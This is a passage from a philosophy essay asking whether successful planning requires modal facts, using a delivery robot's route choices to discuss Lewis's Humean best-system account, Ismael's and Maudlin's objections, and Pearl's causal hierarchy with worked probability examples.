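Step 2 is less secure, because a planner can choose correctly from false predictions. Suppose the parcel is due in ten minutes and the program predicts six minutes for the ramp and fifteen for the lift, when the true figures are eight and twelve. Both predictions are wrong, but the robot is still right to take the ramp. A program that always predicted half the correct time would be wrong about every journey and still rank the routes correctly.

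We can repair step 2 by requiring true comparisons instead of true predictions. "The lift would take longer than the ramp" is true in this example, and it is partly about a journey that never happens, so the rest of the argument can go ahead as before.

But a planner can do well even if its comparisons are false. If the lift would take five minutes but the program still predicts fifteen, the robot takes the ramp every morning and arrives on time after eight minutes. To explain its punctual deliveries, we need to know only that its predictions about the ramp are accurate enough. Those predictions are about journeys that actually happen.

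A defender of the argument can reply that a successful planner picks the best option available, so this robot fails every morning. But that standard compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had chosen differently, so someone who doubts that there are modal facts can deny that we have observed this kind of success. The word "reliably" raises the same problem. If it means that the robot has usually arrived on time, its reliability is a pattern in actual events. If it means that the robot would also have arrived on time in different circumstances, then what the argument sets out to explain already includes a modal fact.

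A fairer test is to let some robots plan and others choose routes at random. If the planners are on time more often, both sides can accept that regularity, and it needs an explanation. The planners' advantage suggests that their rankings match something about how journeys by lift and by ramp turn out. That is good evidence against the idea that predictions about untaken options are idle. But it doesn't establish that there is a true conditional about the lift each morning, since the rankings might match only a general pattern in the journeys robots have made.

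### One morning or the whole of history

Humeans accept most of steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3. They agree that nothing that happened inside the lift that morning makes it true that the robot would have been late, since the robot wasn't there. But they think the pattern of events across all of history determines the laws, and that the laws and the state of the building together determine when the robot would have arrived. Step 3 is easy to accept as a claim about one morning, but the argument works only if it is true of everything that ever happens.

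Lewis's position shows why this distinction matters, because he believed in other universes but gave a Humean account of this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that this account covers counterfactual dependence as well as laws and chances. Lewis agreed that a full account of "the robot would have been late" has to mention things beyond our universe, but he thought that the events in our universe determine whether the conditional is true here. He could accept step 4 if it means that we need other worlds to analyse the conditional, but he would reject it if it means that the conditional could have been false even though everything in the actual world happened exactly as it did.

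Maudlin argues for this last possibility with an example about coins. Suppose that a law gives every coin flip a 50% chance of heads, and that people only ever flip a limited number of coins. By extraordinary luck, they all land heads. "All flipped coins land heads" is simple and very informative about this world, so on Lewis's account it ought to count as a law. Maudlin thinks it plainly isn't one. If someone had flipped another coin, it could have landed tails, even though the same record of flips would also fit a world in which coins have to land heads.

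Many people will share Maudlin's intuition, and it seriously challenges the Humean account of laws. It gives much less support to an argument from successful planning. Maudlin says that the people in this world would be rational to think that coins always land heads. A planner that shared their mistake and always bet on heads would win every time, and one that knew the true law would do no better. The fact that distinguishes Maudlin's two worlds therefore does not help explain why anyone's plans succeed. To support step 4, we would need two worlds with the same events but different modal facts, where the difference helps explain why planners in one of them do well. It is hard to see how there could be such a case, since the planners would have the same record of success in both worlds.

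A better response for a defender of step 4 is to ask why the pattern of events is orderly enough for planning to work. If laws or powers produce the pattern, they may explain why planners succeed in both worlds, even if no comparison of the records could reveal those laws or powers.

### Why other worlds would matter here

Even if the argument succeeds and there are further facts, we still need to know why an agent should consult them when it decides what to do. Ismael puts this challenge to anyone who treats possibilities as real things of some kind. If beliefs about what would happen are beliefs about other worlds, why should they guide action in ours? Some philosophers replace other worlds with linguistic descriptions, which at least exist in our world, but it is just as unclear why a set of sentences should matter to a robot's decisions. Answering that the sentences represent possibilities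 doesn't help, because we still need to explain why possibilities are relevant.

Rees quotes an earlier version of this challenge from Simon Blackburn. Blackburn said that if possible worlds were a separate realm of fact, people interested in the actual world could ignore them, just as someone interested only in the here and now could ignore neighbouring countries. Kripke made a related complaint about Lewis's analysis, using the example of Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 American presidential election. Lewis takes "Humphrey might have won" to mean that a counterpart of Humphrey wins in another world. Kripke replied that Humphrey probably couldn't care less whether someone else won, however similar that person was to him.

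Lewis answered that Humphrey himself is someone who might have won, because he has a counterpart who wins. De thinks this doesn't explain why the counterpart is relevant. He imagines an oracle who knows whether each modal sentence is true. "Humphrey might have won" would be true exactly when the oracle knows it, but the oracle's knowledge would not make it true. Lewis's worlds might likewise match the modal truths without explaining them.

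Lewis's best reply is that the relevant worlds count as close because they have the same laws as ours and contain a lift with the same motor and the same crowd of passengers. A belief that robots in those worlds are late is therefore informative about the lift in this building, so it is sensible to act on it. We rely on similarity in much the same way when we learn from other people. De points out that if two men, Tim and Jim, have very similar bodies, we can discover that Tim can lift a stone by watching Jim lift it.

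Jim is observable, unlike a robot in another universe. De also notes that Jim's lifting the stone is evidence of Tim's ability but doesn't constitute it. The reply therefore works only by tracing the belief's practical value to the actual lift and the actual laws, which Lewis takes to be patterns in actual events. It shows that people who believe in other worlds can act sensibly, but on this account those worlds explain little about why their actions succeed.

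People who believe in powers don't have this difficulty, or at least not in the same form. The power to be picked up belongs to the mug the drinker is reaching for, and the slowness belongs to the lift the robot might enter. Rees argues that this isn't enough. He compares powers with objective chances. Lewis thought that knowing about an objective chance should constrain how confident we are, and that nothing could be a chance otherwise. He told his opponents not to call anything a chance until they had shown that it could do this. Similarly, Rees thinks that positing basic modal properties doesn't yet explain how knowledge of them could guide deliberation.

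The defender of powers can answer that what a power does is part of what it is. Someone who learns that the lift is disposed to stop at every floor has learned what it will do if he gets in and nothing interferes, so he needs no further reason to think this is relevant to his choice. This answers the question of relevance fairly well, but Rees could still ask why we should believe that the lift has such a power and not just a long history of stopping at every floor. The most promising answer is that the power explains the history. If the same feature of the lift produced yesterday's delays and would produce another today, the robot has a reason to learn from the log.

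Maudlin can say something similar about laws, since he thinks they govern how each state of the world leads to the next. Ismael sees the appeal of the idea that laws enforce the regularities we observe. She accepts that anyone who gives it up needs another explanation of why induction works in our world, and she does not offer one in this essay.

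## Explaining successful planning by regularities alone

Someone who doesn't believe in governing laws can start by asking why the program plans well, which is a smaller question than why the universe is orderly. The robot isn't in the lift this morning, but robots ride in lifts on other mornings, and the program may have learned from those journeys. If it predicts such journeys correctly, that may be enough to explain why it plans well.

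### The same option on other days

Suppose half of all mornings are crowded. Robots that take the lift average 12 minutes per delivery on crowded mornings and 5 on quiet ones. The ramp always takes 8 minutes. A program that has learned these averages takes the ramp on crowded mornings and the lift on quiet ones, so its deliveries average 6.5 minutes. Robots that always take the ramp average 8 minutes, and those that always take the lift average 8.5.

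We can explain the planner's lead without saying what would have happened in the lift on any particular crowded morning. Its figure of 12 minutes is accurate for the lift journeys that other robots make on crowded mornings. The comparison uses only averages of actual journeys and arithmetic on them. According to this coverage argument, when one agent passes over an option, other agents take it in similar circumstances. A planner can therefore be right about a type of case even when no event in the particular case could match its prediction.

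The argument holds only if the log isn't skewed. If robots used the lift only for light parcels, the averages could mislead a robot carrying a heavy one.

It also isn't obvious which type a given morning belongs to. This one was crowded, but it was also a wet Tuesday and the parcel contained glass. If we keep adding details, we end up with a type whose only member is this morning, when the robot took the ramp. Ismael gives a partial answer. She holds that a class of cases has well-defined probabilities only if the frequencies in it stay stable however we select cases from it. If crowded lift journeys take about 12 minutes in wet weather and dry, with glass and without, we can ignore the weather and the glass. That stability is a further pattern in actual events, but we can check for it only in groups with several members. If a film crew fills the lift with equipment on just one morning in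 history, we can't tell from records of similar mornings whether the usual average applied.

### Options that nobody has tried

This simple kind of coverage fails when nobody ever takes the option. Suppose another parcel has to go down one floor, a drop of 4 metres, and the program considers pushing it over the stair rail. Suppose also that nobody in any building ever does this with a parcel. The program can still calculate the landing speed with the formula v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and h is the height. The parcel would land at about 8.9 metres per second. If the contents break at anything above 3 metres per second, the program should reject the idea.

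The obvious response is to look for a more general regularity. People have dropped many other objects, and the formula fits those falls well when air resistance is small. Dohrn (2020), in *A Humean modal epistemology*, thinks people deal with new situations in roughly this way. On his account, imagination cuts up patterns we have experienced and recombines them, and experience makes some combinations easier to imagine than others. For example, it is easy to imagine a row of dominoes falling one after another, and slightly harder to imagine a domino staying upright when its neighbour hits it.

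Dohrn cites an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched a ball bounce inside a box with three openings on one side and one on the other. Before the ball came out, they looked towards the side with three openings, and their looking times indicated surprise when it came out of the other side. They had no information about how often the ball came out of either side. Dohrn suggests that the infants treated the four openings as equally likely exits, and that they framed the situation this way largely because of their experience with balls.

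He thinks such guesses are useful because creatures like us would not have developed in surroundings without regularities, and because the guesses stay reliable as long as the same regularities continue. He allows that science may discover real ties between events, so he doesn't claim that regularities are all there is. But his account of everyday success relies mainly on regularities continuing, and it leaves open which ones we should expect to extend to a new case.

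### Accidental regularities

Some regularities are useless for planning. Cumming and Winans (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Abduction*, discuss someone who sees that everybody at a bus stop is wearing a hat. This is no reason to say that Pennie would be wearing a hat if she were there, whereas a habit of always putting on a hat to go out would be. In another of their examples, all the coins that have fallen down the back of a sofa happen to be silver. A planner that relied on this regularity to turn a copper coin silver would fail.

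Cumming and Winans attribute the difference to the direction of explanation. "Every coin behind the sofa is silver" is true partly because this coin is silver and that coin is silver, whereas a law helps to explain its instances.

They find the same contrast in sentences about what is actually the case. "If Pennie is at that bus stop, she will be wearing a hat" also suggests a habit, and the hats we can see don't support it. They conclude that the restriction comes from the words "will" and "would", not from anything special about counterfactuals. This is mildly encouraging for a Humean, because someone who cared only about actual events would still have to distinguish habits from coincidences to predict the next person at the bus stop. But Humeans have to draw the distinction without assuming any modal facts, so they can't say that laws are the regularities that had to hold.

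### Laws as the best summary

Lewis's solution developed an idea from Ramsey's 1928 manuscript *Universals of Law and of Fact*. Ramsey argued that the laws of nature are the general axioms of a deductive system of all knowledge, together with what follows from them. Lewis replaced the system of all knowledge with a competition between true systems. *Humean Supervenience* (Loewer 1996) sets out the rules of this competition and defends the resulting account of laws.

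Each competing system is a set of axioms that imply only truths. A system is stronger if it gives more information about what happens, and simpler if its axioms are few and mathematically uncomplicated. Making a system stronger often makes it less simple. A list of every event in history would be as informative as possible, but far longer than a system whose only axiom is "Everything is identical to itself", which is very simple but uninformative. The best system has the best balance of simplicity and strength, and a regularity is a law if it is a theorem of that system. The law of gravitation is short and covers a great many falls and orbits. An axiom about the sofa would lengthen the system and only give information about a few coins, so it isn't worth including.

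Chances enter through a third virtue, fit, which is the probability that a system assigns to the actual course of events. Suppose that three out of ten lift journeys have delays. A system on which each journey has a 30% chance of delay gives the actual sequence a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. A system with a 50% chance gives it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Over a thousand journeys with 300 delays, the first system's probability is more than 10³⁵ times the second's. Stating the chance also takes far fewer words than listing which journeys had delays.

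If "every object dropped from 4 metres lands at about 8.9 metres per second" only describes actual falls, it gives no information about what would happen if we dropped a parcel that in fact stays on the landing. Lewis's account of counterfactuals extends the regularity to such untried options. Loewer illustrates the account with the claim that if President Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. To evaluate this claim, we consider a world that matches ours until shortly before the time in question, when a small violation of our laws in Nixon's brain leads him to push the button. Afterwards, everything follows our laws. Lewis counts this world as closer to ours than any in which Nixon pushes the button and nothing happens, because erasing every trace of the push would take large and widespread violations.

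In the parcel example, a tiny violation of natural law in the robot's processor leads the robot to push the parcel over the rail, and the parcel lands at 8.9 metres per second. For the parcel to drift gently down instead, there would have to be further violations all the way to the floor. So Lewis can say that the prediction is true, although no event in our world matches it and the laws it depends on summarise actual events.

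He also explains why the program is right to rely on the formula. It has worked wherever people have used it and then dropped something, and the same theorem covers both those cases and the stair rail. This extends the coverage argument from types of journey to the whole history of falling objects.

Lewis combined this account with a stronger claim, Humean supervenience, which holds that everything about our world depends on the qualities of individual points and how those points are arranged, as a picture on a screen depends on its pixels. Quantum mechanics challenges this claim, because two entangled particles can have a joint state that their separate states don't determine. Loewer suggests replacing ordinary space with a space of many more dimensions, in which each point represents the positions of all the particles at once. The regularity answer doesn't need this repair, because a pattern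 involving two distant particles together is still a pattern of actual events.

### Different laws for the same events

Ismael (2015), in *How to Be Humean*, thinks Lewis gives a good account of how scientists arrive at beliefs about laws, but a bad account of what those beliefs mean. If T is the best system for a complete description of events, and T's being the law is the same fact as the pattern in those events, then neither can be present without the other. Ismael argues that physics allows each without the other.

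Newton's laws allow a history in which a single particle moves in a straight line forever. The best summary of that history would be far simpler than Newton's laws, so on Lewis's account Newton's laws would not be its laws, even though everything in it obeys them. Loewer accepts that, on Lewis's account, some things are physically possible even though they are incompatible with the laws being laws, and he calls this consequence interesting.

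The same history can satisfy different laws. Dohrn reports Maudlin's example of an empty space-time, which satisfies both general relativity and rival theories. Similarly, a law that gives each atom of some kind a 50% chance of decaying within an hour allows exactly the same sequences of decays as a law that gives it a 51% chance. A long record of decays may be excellent evidence for one of these laws, but doesn't entail it. Ismael compares the Humean to a behaviourist, who notices that we learn about people's minds from what they do and wrongly concludes that talk about minds is complicated talk about behaviour.

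Her more serious complaint concerns choice. She thinks agents need beliefs about acts they will never perform, and that it can make sense to try for an exception to a mere regularity but not to a law. She applies the same reasoning to chances, which have to guide our expectations in any case we might come across. A bare summary would cover only the cases that occur, and we can't tell in advance which ones we will meet.

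Ismael also describes a coin that lands heads in half of all its tosses, but whose heads all come before the birth of Socrates or after the year 3011. It would be foolish to accept even odds on heads today. This refutes the simple view that the chance of heads is its frequency over all of history, but it is a much weaker objection to Lewis's account. Suppose people toss the coin a thousand times between those dates and get tails every time. A system with a constant 50% chance of heads gives that run a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A system that includes the two dates is slightly longer but fits the tosses far better, so the best system would probably make tails the better bet.

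### Loewer's reply

Loewer thinks the argument from alternative laws rests on the intuition that two worlds could share all their events and differ in their laws. In his view, this intuition deserves little weight when the subject is science and we can explain in other ways why people have it. He thinks we should judge Lewis's laws by whether they can do what scientists need laws to do, such as explain events and support predictions. If they can, and nothing else does it better, we should call them laws and give up the idea that laws govern. Ismael reports that Loewer grants, in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (2004), that this slightly revises the everyday meaning of "chance".

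Ismael answers that her argument rests on how physicists use theories, not on intuition. They use the solutions of a theory's equations to represent what is possible according to that theory. If we add the rule that the best summary of a history always gives its laws, we have to throw out solutions that the theory allows, such as the lonely particle under Newton's laws. She also denies that a mere summary could serve Loewer's purpose, because it lacks the implications about untaken options that planners need.

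Her first point is strong against anyone who thinks "this is a law" means the same as "this follows from the best summary". But Loewer has said he is willing to revise the meaning of "law", so for him the only question is what we would lose by doing so.

On the second point, Lewis has more resources than Ismael allows. His planner uses both the summary and the rule for evaluating counterfactuals, which together give a definite answer about the parcel and the stair rail. Ismael can reply that this rule introduces the modal content, since someone who knew only the summary would have no reason to apply it to a parcel that never falls. That seems right, and it means a planner must do more with its record of events than store it. Whether anything in the world has to correspond to that extra step is a separate question, and here Ismael agrees with Lewis that the world consists of particular events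 and their arrangement. So even if her objection succeeds completely, it doesn't support the view that planners depend on further facts.

### Prepared solutions

Ismael instead asks what beliefs about laws and chances are for. She calls them "partially prepared solutions to frequently encountered problems", a phrase the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied to ship's instruments such as the compass. A navigator could work out a course from raw observations every time, but with an instrument, part of the work is already done. Likewise, someone who believes that a lift is slow when crowded has already turned many past journeys into guidance for the next choice. We use beliefs about chances to decide how confident to be when we lack specific information, and beliefs about causes to decide what to do when we want a certain result.

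She compares this to an old atlas with transparent sheets over the map. The map shows what happens and where. The sheets add laws, chances and causal routes, which people infer from what they know of the map and use to find their way. Observations support what is drawn on the sheets, but a sheet can have implications for journeys that nobody makes. She therefore separates the evidence for a modal belief, which consists of actual events, from its content, which goes beyond them.

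Ramsey made a similar change a year after his manuscript on deductive systems. In *General Propositions and Causality*, he rejected his earlier theory and described laws as rules for judging "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". The philosopher Huw Price discusses the change in his *Epilogue*. Ramsey had once treated "everything is F" as an infinitely long conjunction (this is F, that is F, and so on). He now denied that it was a conjunction and concluded that it wasn't a proposition. He treated causal judgements the same way, and said he was offering a psychological analysis of them, not a metaphysics of causation.

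Lewis built on the theory that Ramsey abandoned, while Ismael's view is closer to Ramsey's later theory. Unlike the later Ramsey, she accepts that claims about laws are true and have content. She denies only that we need special modal objects to explain how people form and use beliefs about laws.

Ismael rejects the assumption that each true statement matches its own piece of the world. Price illustrates the assumption by comparing true statements to the stickers in a child's puzzle book, which the child has to put on the matching objects in a picture, such as a bridge or a koala. Ismael points out that Lewis's laws already fit this model badly. On his account, the best summary of the whole of history helps make it true both that a radium atom has a certain chance of decaying and that a person could swim the English Channel. If all such statements match the same enormous object, we learn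 more about the beliefs they express by looking at what people do with them.

In *On Whether the Atemporal Conception of the World Is Also Amodal*, Ismael explains where possibilities come from using a robot designed by the physicist James Hartle. The robot builds an image of its surroundings, stores earlier images in a row of registers, and uses both to decide what to do. Hartle wanted to show how a division into past, present and future could arise for such a machine in a universe where all events are equally real. Ismael adds a richer memory and the ability to reflect on its own states, so that the robot distinguishes what it knows from what is the case, and what it does from what merely happens. The first distinction gives it epistemic possibilities, and the second gives it options. Someone who could see the whole of history from outside would find only one course of events, but could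 still describe the robot's options as a relation between the robot and those events, just as "nearby" describes a relation to somebody's position.

Ismael also compares a frog's brain predicting where a fly will be with Hamlet considering what would happen if he killed the king, if he tried and failed, and if he did nothing. Hamlet's problem is harder, but she sees no difference in principle between the two kinds of induction, because both extend past regularities to a new case, whether or not that case turns out to be actual.

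This explains how a planner could come to have options and predictions about them. To explain why the predictions are good, Ismael relies on regularities that hold at many times and places and are largely indifferent to the individual choices they guide. The lift is slow on crowded mornings whichever robot is choosing, so the program can hold that fact fixed while it compares routes. Critics will say that "indifferent" is a modal word, because it means that the lift would have been slow whatever the robot had chosen. We can partly restate this as a pattern in which lifts are slow on crowded mornings both when robots ride them and when robots take the ramp instead. Ismael accepts the more general charge that her explanation uses modal vocabulary throughout. She thinks that every explanation does, and that we can't infer from the way we explain things that reality contains basic modal facts.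 Her position is consistent, but it will satisfy only those who already doubt that every useful part of an explanation must match a part of the world.

### Two worlds with one history

If one history fits several sets of laws, as Ismael and Maudlin claim, two worlds could match in every event, from the positions of the lifts to the signals inside each robot's processor, but differ in some modal fact. Every agent would then get the same score in both worlds on any measure of success calculated from events, such as the number of parcels delivered on time or the energy used.

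The counter from McCarthy and Hayes's example illustrates this. Suppose a planner can send it a 1 or a 2 at each tick, and wants to get it from state 0 to state 4 as quickly as possible. In world A, the counter always adds the signal to its state. In world B, it does the same, except that a 1 received in state 0 would send it straight to 4. In both worlds, the planner believes the rule that is correct in A and sends two 2s, so the counter goes from 0 to 2 to 4. No one in either world ever sends a 1 to a counter in state 0.

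The planner has made the best choice in A, but in B it has missed an option that would have worked in half the time. In both worlds it receives the same signals, makes the same predictions and reaches its goal at the second tick. It could have discovered the difference by sending a 1 at the start, but then the two histories would no longer have matched.

No record of actual success, however long, could therefore be evidence for one of these worlds over the other. An engineer who scored every planner that will ever exist would get the same scores in both. The scores would differ only if the engineer measured each planner against what it could have achieved, and that already assumes the facts in dispute. So nobody can argue for modal facts of this kind by claiming that agents do better in worlds that have them.

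Modal facts may still explain something. A film of a falling stone could match a perfect animation in every frame, but the film's frames still look as they do because a stone fell. In the same way, a law could explain why events in A follow a pattern, even if the same events could have occurred under another law. Maudlin's coins, which always land heads, are a similar case. Someone who bets on heads every time is extremely lucky if the coins are fair, but not lucky at all if they have to land heads. A believer in modal facts can say that the winnings are the same in both cases but have different explanations.

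A Humean will object that if A and B have the same events, they have the same best system, which presumably contains the simple rule of addition. On Lewis's account, sending a 1 would therefore have taken the counter to 1 in both worlds, so world B as described isn't possible. The comparison can't show that Lewis is wrong, since it depends on a pair of worlds he rejects. For the same reason, it need not trouble someone who believes in governing laws.

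### Is it a coincidence that patterns continue?

Many people reject the Humean account because it seems to make the world's order an accident. If no law or power makes parcels fall, the fact that others fell seems to give no reason why the next one should. Lewis's own principle of recombination, which Dohrn quotes, strengthens this objection. Roughly, the principle is that anything can coexist with anything else, provided they are in different places or times. So there is a possible world that matches ours until noon tomorrow, after which dropped parcels hover, and another where they turn into doves. There are far more ways for the pattern to break than to continue. If nothing favours its continuing, every successful plan looks like astonishing luck.

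The Humean can question the step from "more ways" to "more likely". To call our history improbable, we need a probability for each whole history, and the objection relies on the unstated assumption that every possible continuation is equally probable. If each of a thousand dropped parcels had an independent 50% chance of falling, the chance that they would all fall would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But we have no reason to think the chance is 50%, and the record is overwhelming evidence against it. On Lewis's account, chances come from the best system for a history, not from a random selection of that history from all the possible ones.

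Someone who believes in governing laws still needs induction to justify the robot's trust in its log, as the Humean does. A law that makes objects fall at all times would have produced every fall so far, and so would a law that makes them fall only until noon tomorrow. To prefer the first law, we have to assume that simple patterns are a better guide to the unobserved than complicated ones, and the Humean assumes the same.

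The believer in governing laws has a better argument about the past. A law that makes things fall would lead us to expect the order we have seen, and the Humean seems to have no other explanation for it. Dohrn's remark about evolution helps a little, because it explains why planners, wherever they exist, have an orderly history behind them, but it doesn't explain why there is any order for them to evolve in. Nor can a Humean say that the laws produced the pattern, since on the Humean account the pattern determines what the laws are. Cumming and Winans's contrast makes the problem harder, because if laws depend on their instances, they look more like the generalisation about the silver coins than like something that explains those instances.

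A Humean can answer that there are two kinds of explanation here. We explain why a parcel hit the floor at 8.9 metres per second by deriving the speed from the height and a law that covers countless other falls. This is informative even if all those falls together make the generalisation a law, because one parcel contributes almost nothing to the total. The generalisation about the coins behind the sofa covers too few coins to be informative in this way. This answer lets the Humean explain each event by the pattern, but it doesn't explain the pattern as a whole.

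The Humean has to accept that as a fact with no further explanation. People who believe in governing laws also have to accept something unexplained, the laws themselves, since on Maudlin's view nothing more fundamental makes them what they are. The choice between the two views depends largely on whether governing explains anything or is, as Loewer thinks, only a metaphor that science can do without.

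## Which regularities a planner needs: correlations and the effects of actions

Whether or not laws govern events, a planner that relies on regularities needs the right kind. Some regularities are correlations in what people happened to do, and others are patterns in what follows when someone sets an action independently of its usual causes. A planner that confuses the two can learn a true regularity about past journeys and still choose the wrong route, and it can do worse than a planner that knows nothing.

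### A true correlation that leads to a bad choice

Suppose half of all days are dry and half are wet. Before the robot had a planning program, a human operator chose its route. He chose the ramp on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet days. On dry days, the robot is on time with a probability of 0.8 by ramp and 0.9 by lift. On wet days, the probabilities are 0.2 by ramp and 0.4 by lift. The table shows a typical log of 1,000 days.

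| Weather | Route | Days | Days on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Ramp | 450 | 360 |
| Dry | Lift | 50 | 45 |
| Wet | Ramp | 50 | 10 |
| Wet | Lift | 450 | 180 |

The robot was on time on 370 of the 500 days it took the ramp (0.74) and on 225 of the 500 days it took the lift (0.45). A program that learned only these two figures would always take the ramp. But the lift is better in both kinds of weather. The ramp has the better overall record because the operator mostly chose it on dry days, when both routes do well.

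To calculate how often the robot would be on time by each route, we have to set the route independently of the weather. If the robot takes the ramp every day, half of those days will be dry, so its probability of being on time is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If it takes the lift every day, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. A program that copied the correlation would predict 0.74 for the ramp but get 0.50, because using the ramp in all weathers removes the link between route and weather that produced the 0.74. Choosing the route by coin toss each morning would give a higher average, 0.575.

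### Structural causal models and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard way to write this difference down. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the full definitions. A structural causal model has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and some background factors; and a probability distribution over the background variables. A model of the robot's days needs three equations:

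- weather = f₁(U₁)
- route = f₂(weather, U₂)
- punctuality = f₃(route, weather, U₃)

We can let each U be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The day is dry if U₁ is below 0.5. On a dry day, the robot takes the ramp if U₂ is below 0.9, and if it takes the ramp, it arrives on time if U₃ is below 0.8. The other cases work the same way. If we run the equations many times, we get roughly the same frequencies as in the operator's log.

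An intervention replaces one of the equations with a constant. In Pearl's notation, do(route = lift) replaces the second equation with "route = lift" and leaves the other equations and the background probabilities unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes did something similar when they cut an automaton's signal line and fed in their own signal. Among days when the robot took the lift, the probability that it was on time is P(on time | route = lift) = 0.45. If something outside the model sends the robot by lift whatever the weather, the probability is P(on time | do(route = lift)) = 0.65.

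Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug whose figures reverse in the same way. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But survival would be only 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, so the doctors are right to prescribe it selectively, although treating everyone would be worse than treating nobody. A planner that can observe its circumstances therefore needs the effects of its actions in those circumstances, not just their average effect. This makes no difference for the robot, because the lift is better on both dry and wet days.

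Splitting the log by weather works in this building, but the robot's program must also know that weather is the right thing to split by. A second building could have a log with exactly the same numbers, except that "dry" and "wet" describe the robot's wheels when it gets upstairs. The operator there chooses the route by tossing a coin. The lift usually has a wet floor, and wet wheels slow the robot down in the upstairs corridor. Wet wheels are therefore part of how the lift makes the robot late, so the program should plan with the overall figures of 0.74 and 0.45 and take the ramp, even though the right choice in the first building is the lift.

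### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers. Associational questions are about what to expect given what we have seen, such as how often the robot was on time when it took the lift. Interventional questions are about what happens if someone sets a variable. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already gone one way would have gone if something had been different. A structural causal model can be used to answer all three kinds, and Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether the answers in a lower layer ever determine those in a higher one.

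In their definition, a higher layer collapses to a lower one relative to a model M if every model that has the same observed variables as M and agrees with M on all statements in the lower layer also agrees with M on all statements in the higher layer. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. To define the measure, they group together models that agree on every statement in all three layers, represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space, and use Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of volume, on that space. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

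The layers "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. One exception is a model in which a fair coin decides X and Y copies X. Any model that is right about its correlations and the effects of interventions is also right about its counterfactuals. But such exceptions occur only in the step from interventions to counterfactuals. A planner that learns from a log has to get from correlations to the effects of actions, and that step has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same correlations and different effects.

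One of their examples makes it clear how this can happen. Half of a group of patients take a drug, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. In one model, the drug does nothing. In the other, the patients fall into four equal groups:

| Group | Takes the drug? | Recovers? | Would recover if given the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

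The drug would cure everyone in group 4, but none of them takes it. In this model, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters, while in the other model the rate would stay at a half. We could not tell which model is correct from data on who took the drug and who recovered, however much we collected.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because many methods learn about effects by combining observational data with assumptions about which variables affect which. We did this when we used the operator's log to calculate 0.65 for the lift, assuming that weather affects the choice of route and that nothing else affects both the route and punctuality.

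### Experiments are also actual events

The associational layer contains only the pattern that a system produces when its usual causes are left in place, whereas the actual world also contains experiments. So even if correlations never settle the effects of actions, those effects need not be something over and above what happens. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that planners need modal facts, though someone who believes in such facts might take it that way.

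If an engineer chooses the robot's route by coin toss for a year, robots will be on time about 65% of the time in the lift and about 50% on the ramp. If a hospital gives the drug to randomly chosen patients, some will come from group 4, and about three quarters of those treated will recover if the drug helps, compared with about half if it does nothing. These results are also regularities, so the theorem refutes only the view that a planner can manage with correlations from undisturbed behaviour, and a Humean doesn't have to hold that view.

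The mathematics also fits other views of what an intervention is about. *Towards a Modal Logic of Causal Counterfactuals* (Lai and Pustejovsky, 2019) rewrites structural equations as rules for moving between possible worlds, where each world is an assignment of values to the variables.

The reply from experiments has a weakness, because the theorem would still apply if we added a column to the log recording whether a coin or the operator chose the route. In one model, the coin lands one way more often on days when the corridor upstairs is busy, and 0.65 is as misleading as 0.45 was. To treat 0.65 as the effect of taking the lift, the engineer has to assume that only the route links the coin to the robot's punctuality.

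The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up this point as "no causes in, no causes out", which Bareinboim and colleagues treat as an informal version of a consequence of their theorem. Statisticians who work on the subject broadly agree. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed for purely associational analysis.

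Cartwright's point shows that causes can't be inferred from a table of frequencies alone, but whether it counts against Humeans is less clear. They can reply that the engineer's assumption rests on further regularities. People have tossed many coins, and the results have shown no connection with the weather, the crowds or anything else anyone has checked. A simple set of laws covers these results and includes no link between coins and corridors. This justification also goes beyond any table of data, but it relies on more of what actually happens and on a preference for simple summaries, which, as we saw, believers in governing laws need too. So the slogan constrains what a learner can infer from limited data but doesn't settle what makes the causal conclusion true.

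### Possible interventions

James Woodward's theory of causation raises a different problem for the idea that effects are patterns in trials. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds roughly that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention on the robot's route must override the usual influences and determine the route by itself. It must affect punctuality only through the route, and it must not be correlated with other causes of punctuality. Choosing the route by coin toss normally meets these conditions, but sending the robot by lift only when the lobby looks empty does not, because an empty lobby is itself a reason to expect a quick journey.

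This definition uses the notion of a cause several times, so it can't reduce causation to anything simpler, and Woodward doesn't intend it to. It also refers to *possible* interventions, so pushing the parcel over the stair rail could still be a cause of breakage even though nobody ever does it, because an intervention would break the parcel. If the effect of an action were just a pattern in actual trials of that action, pushing the parcel over the rail would have no effect, because there are no such trials.

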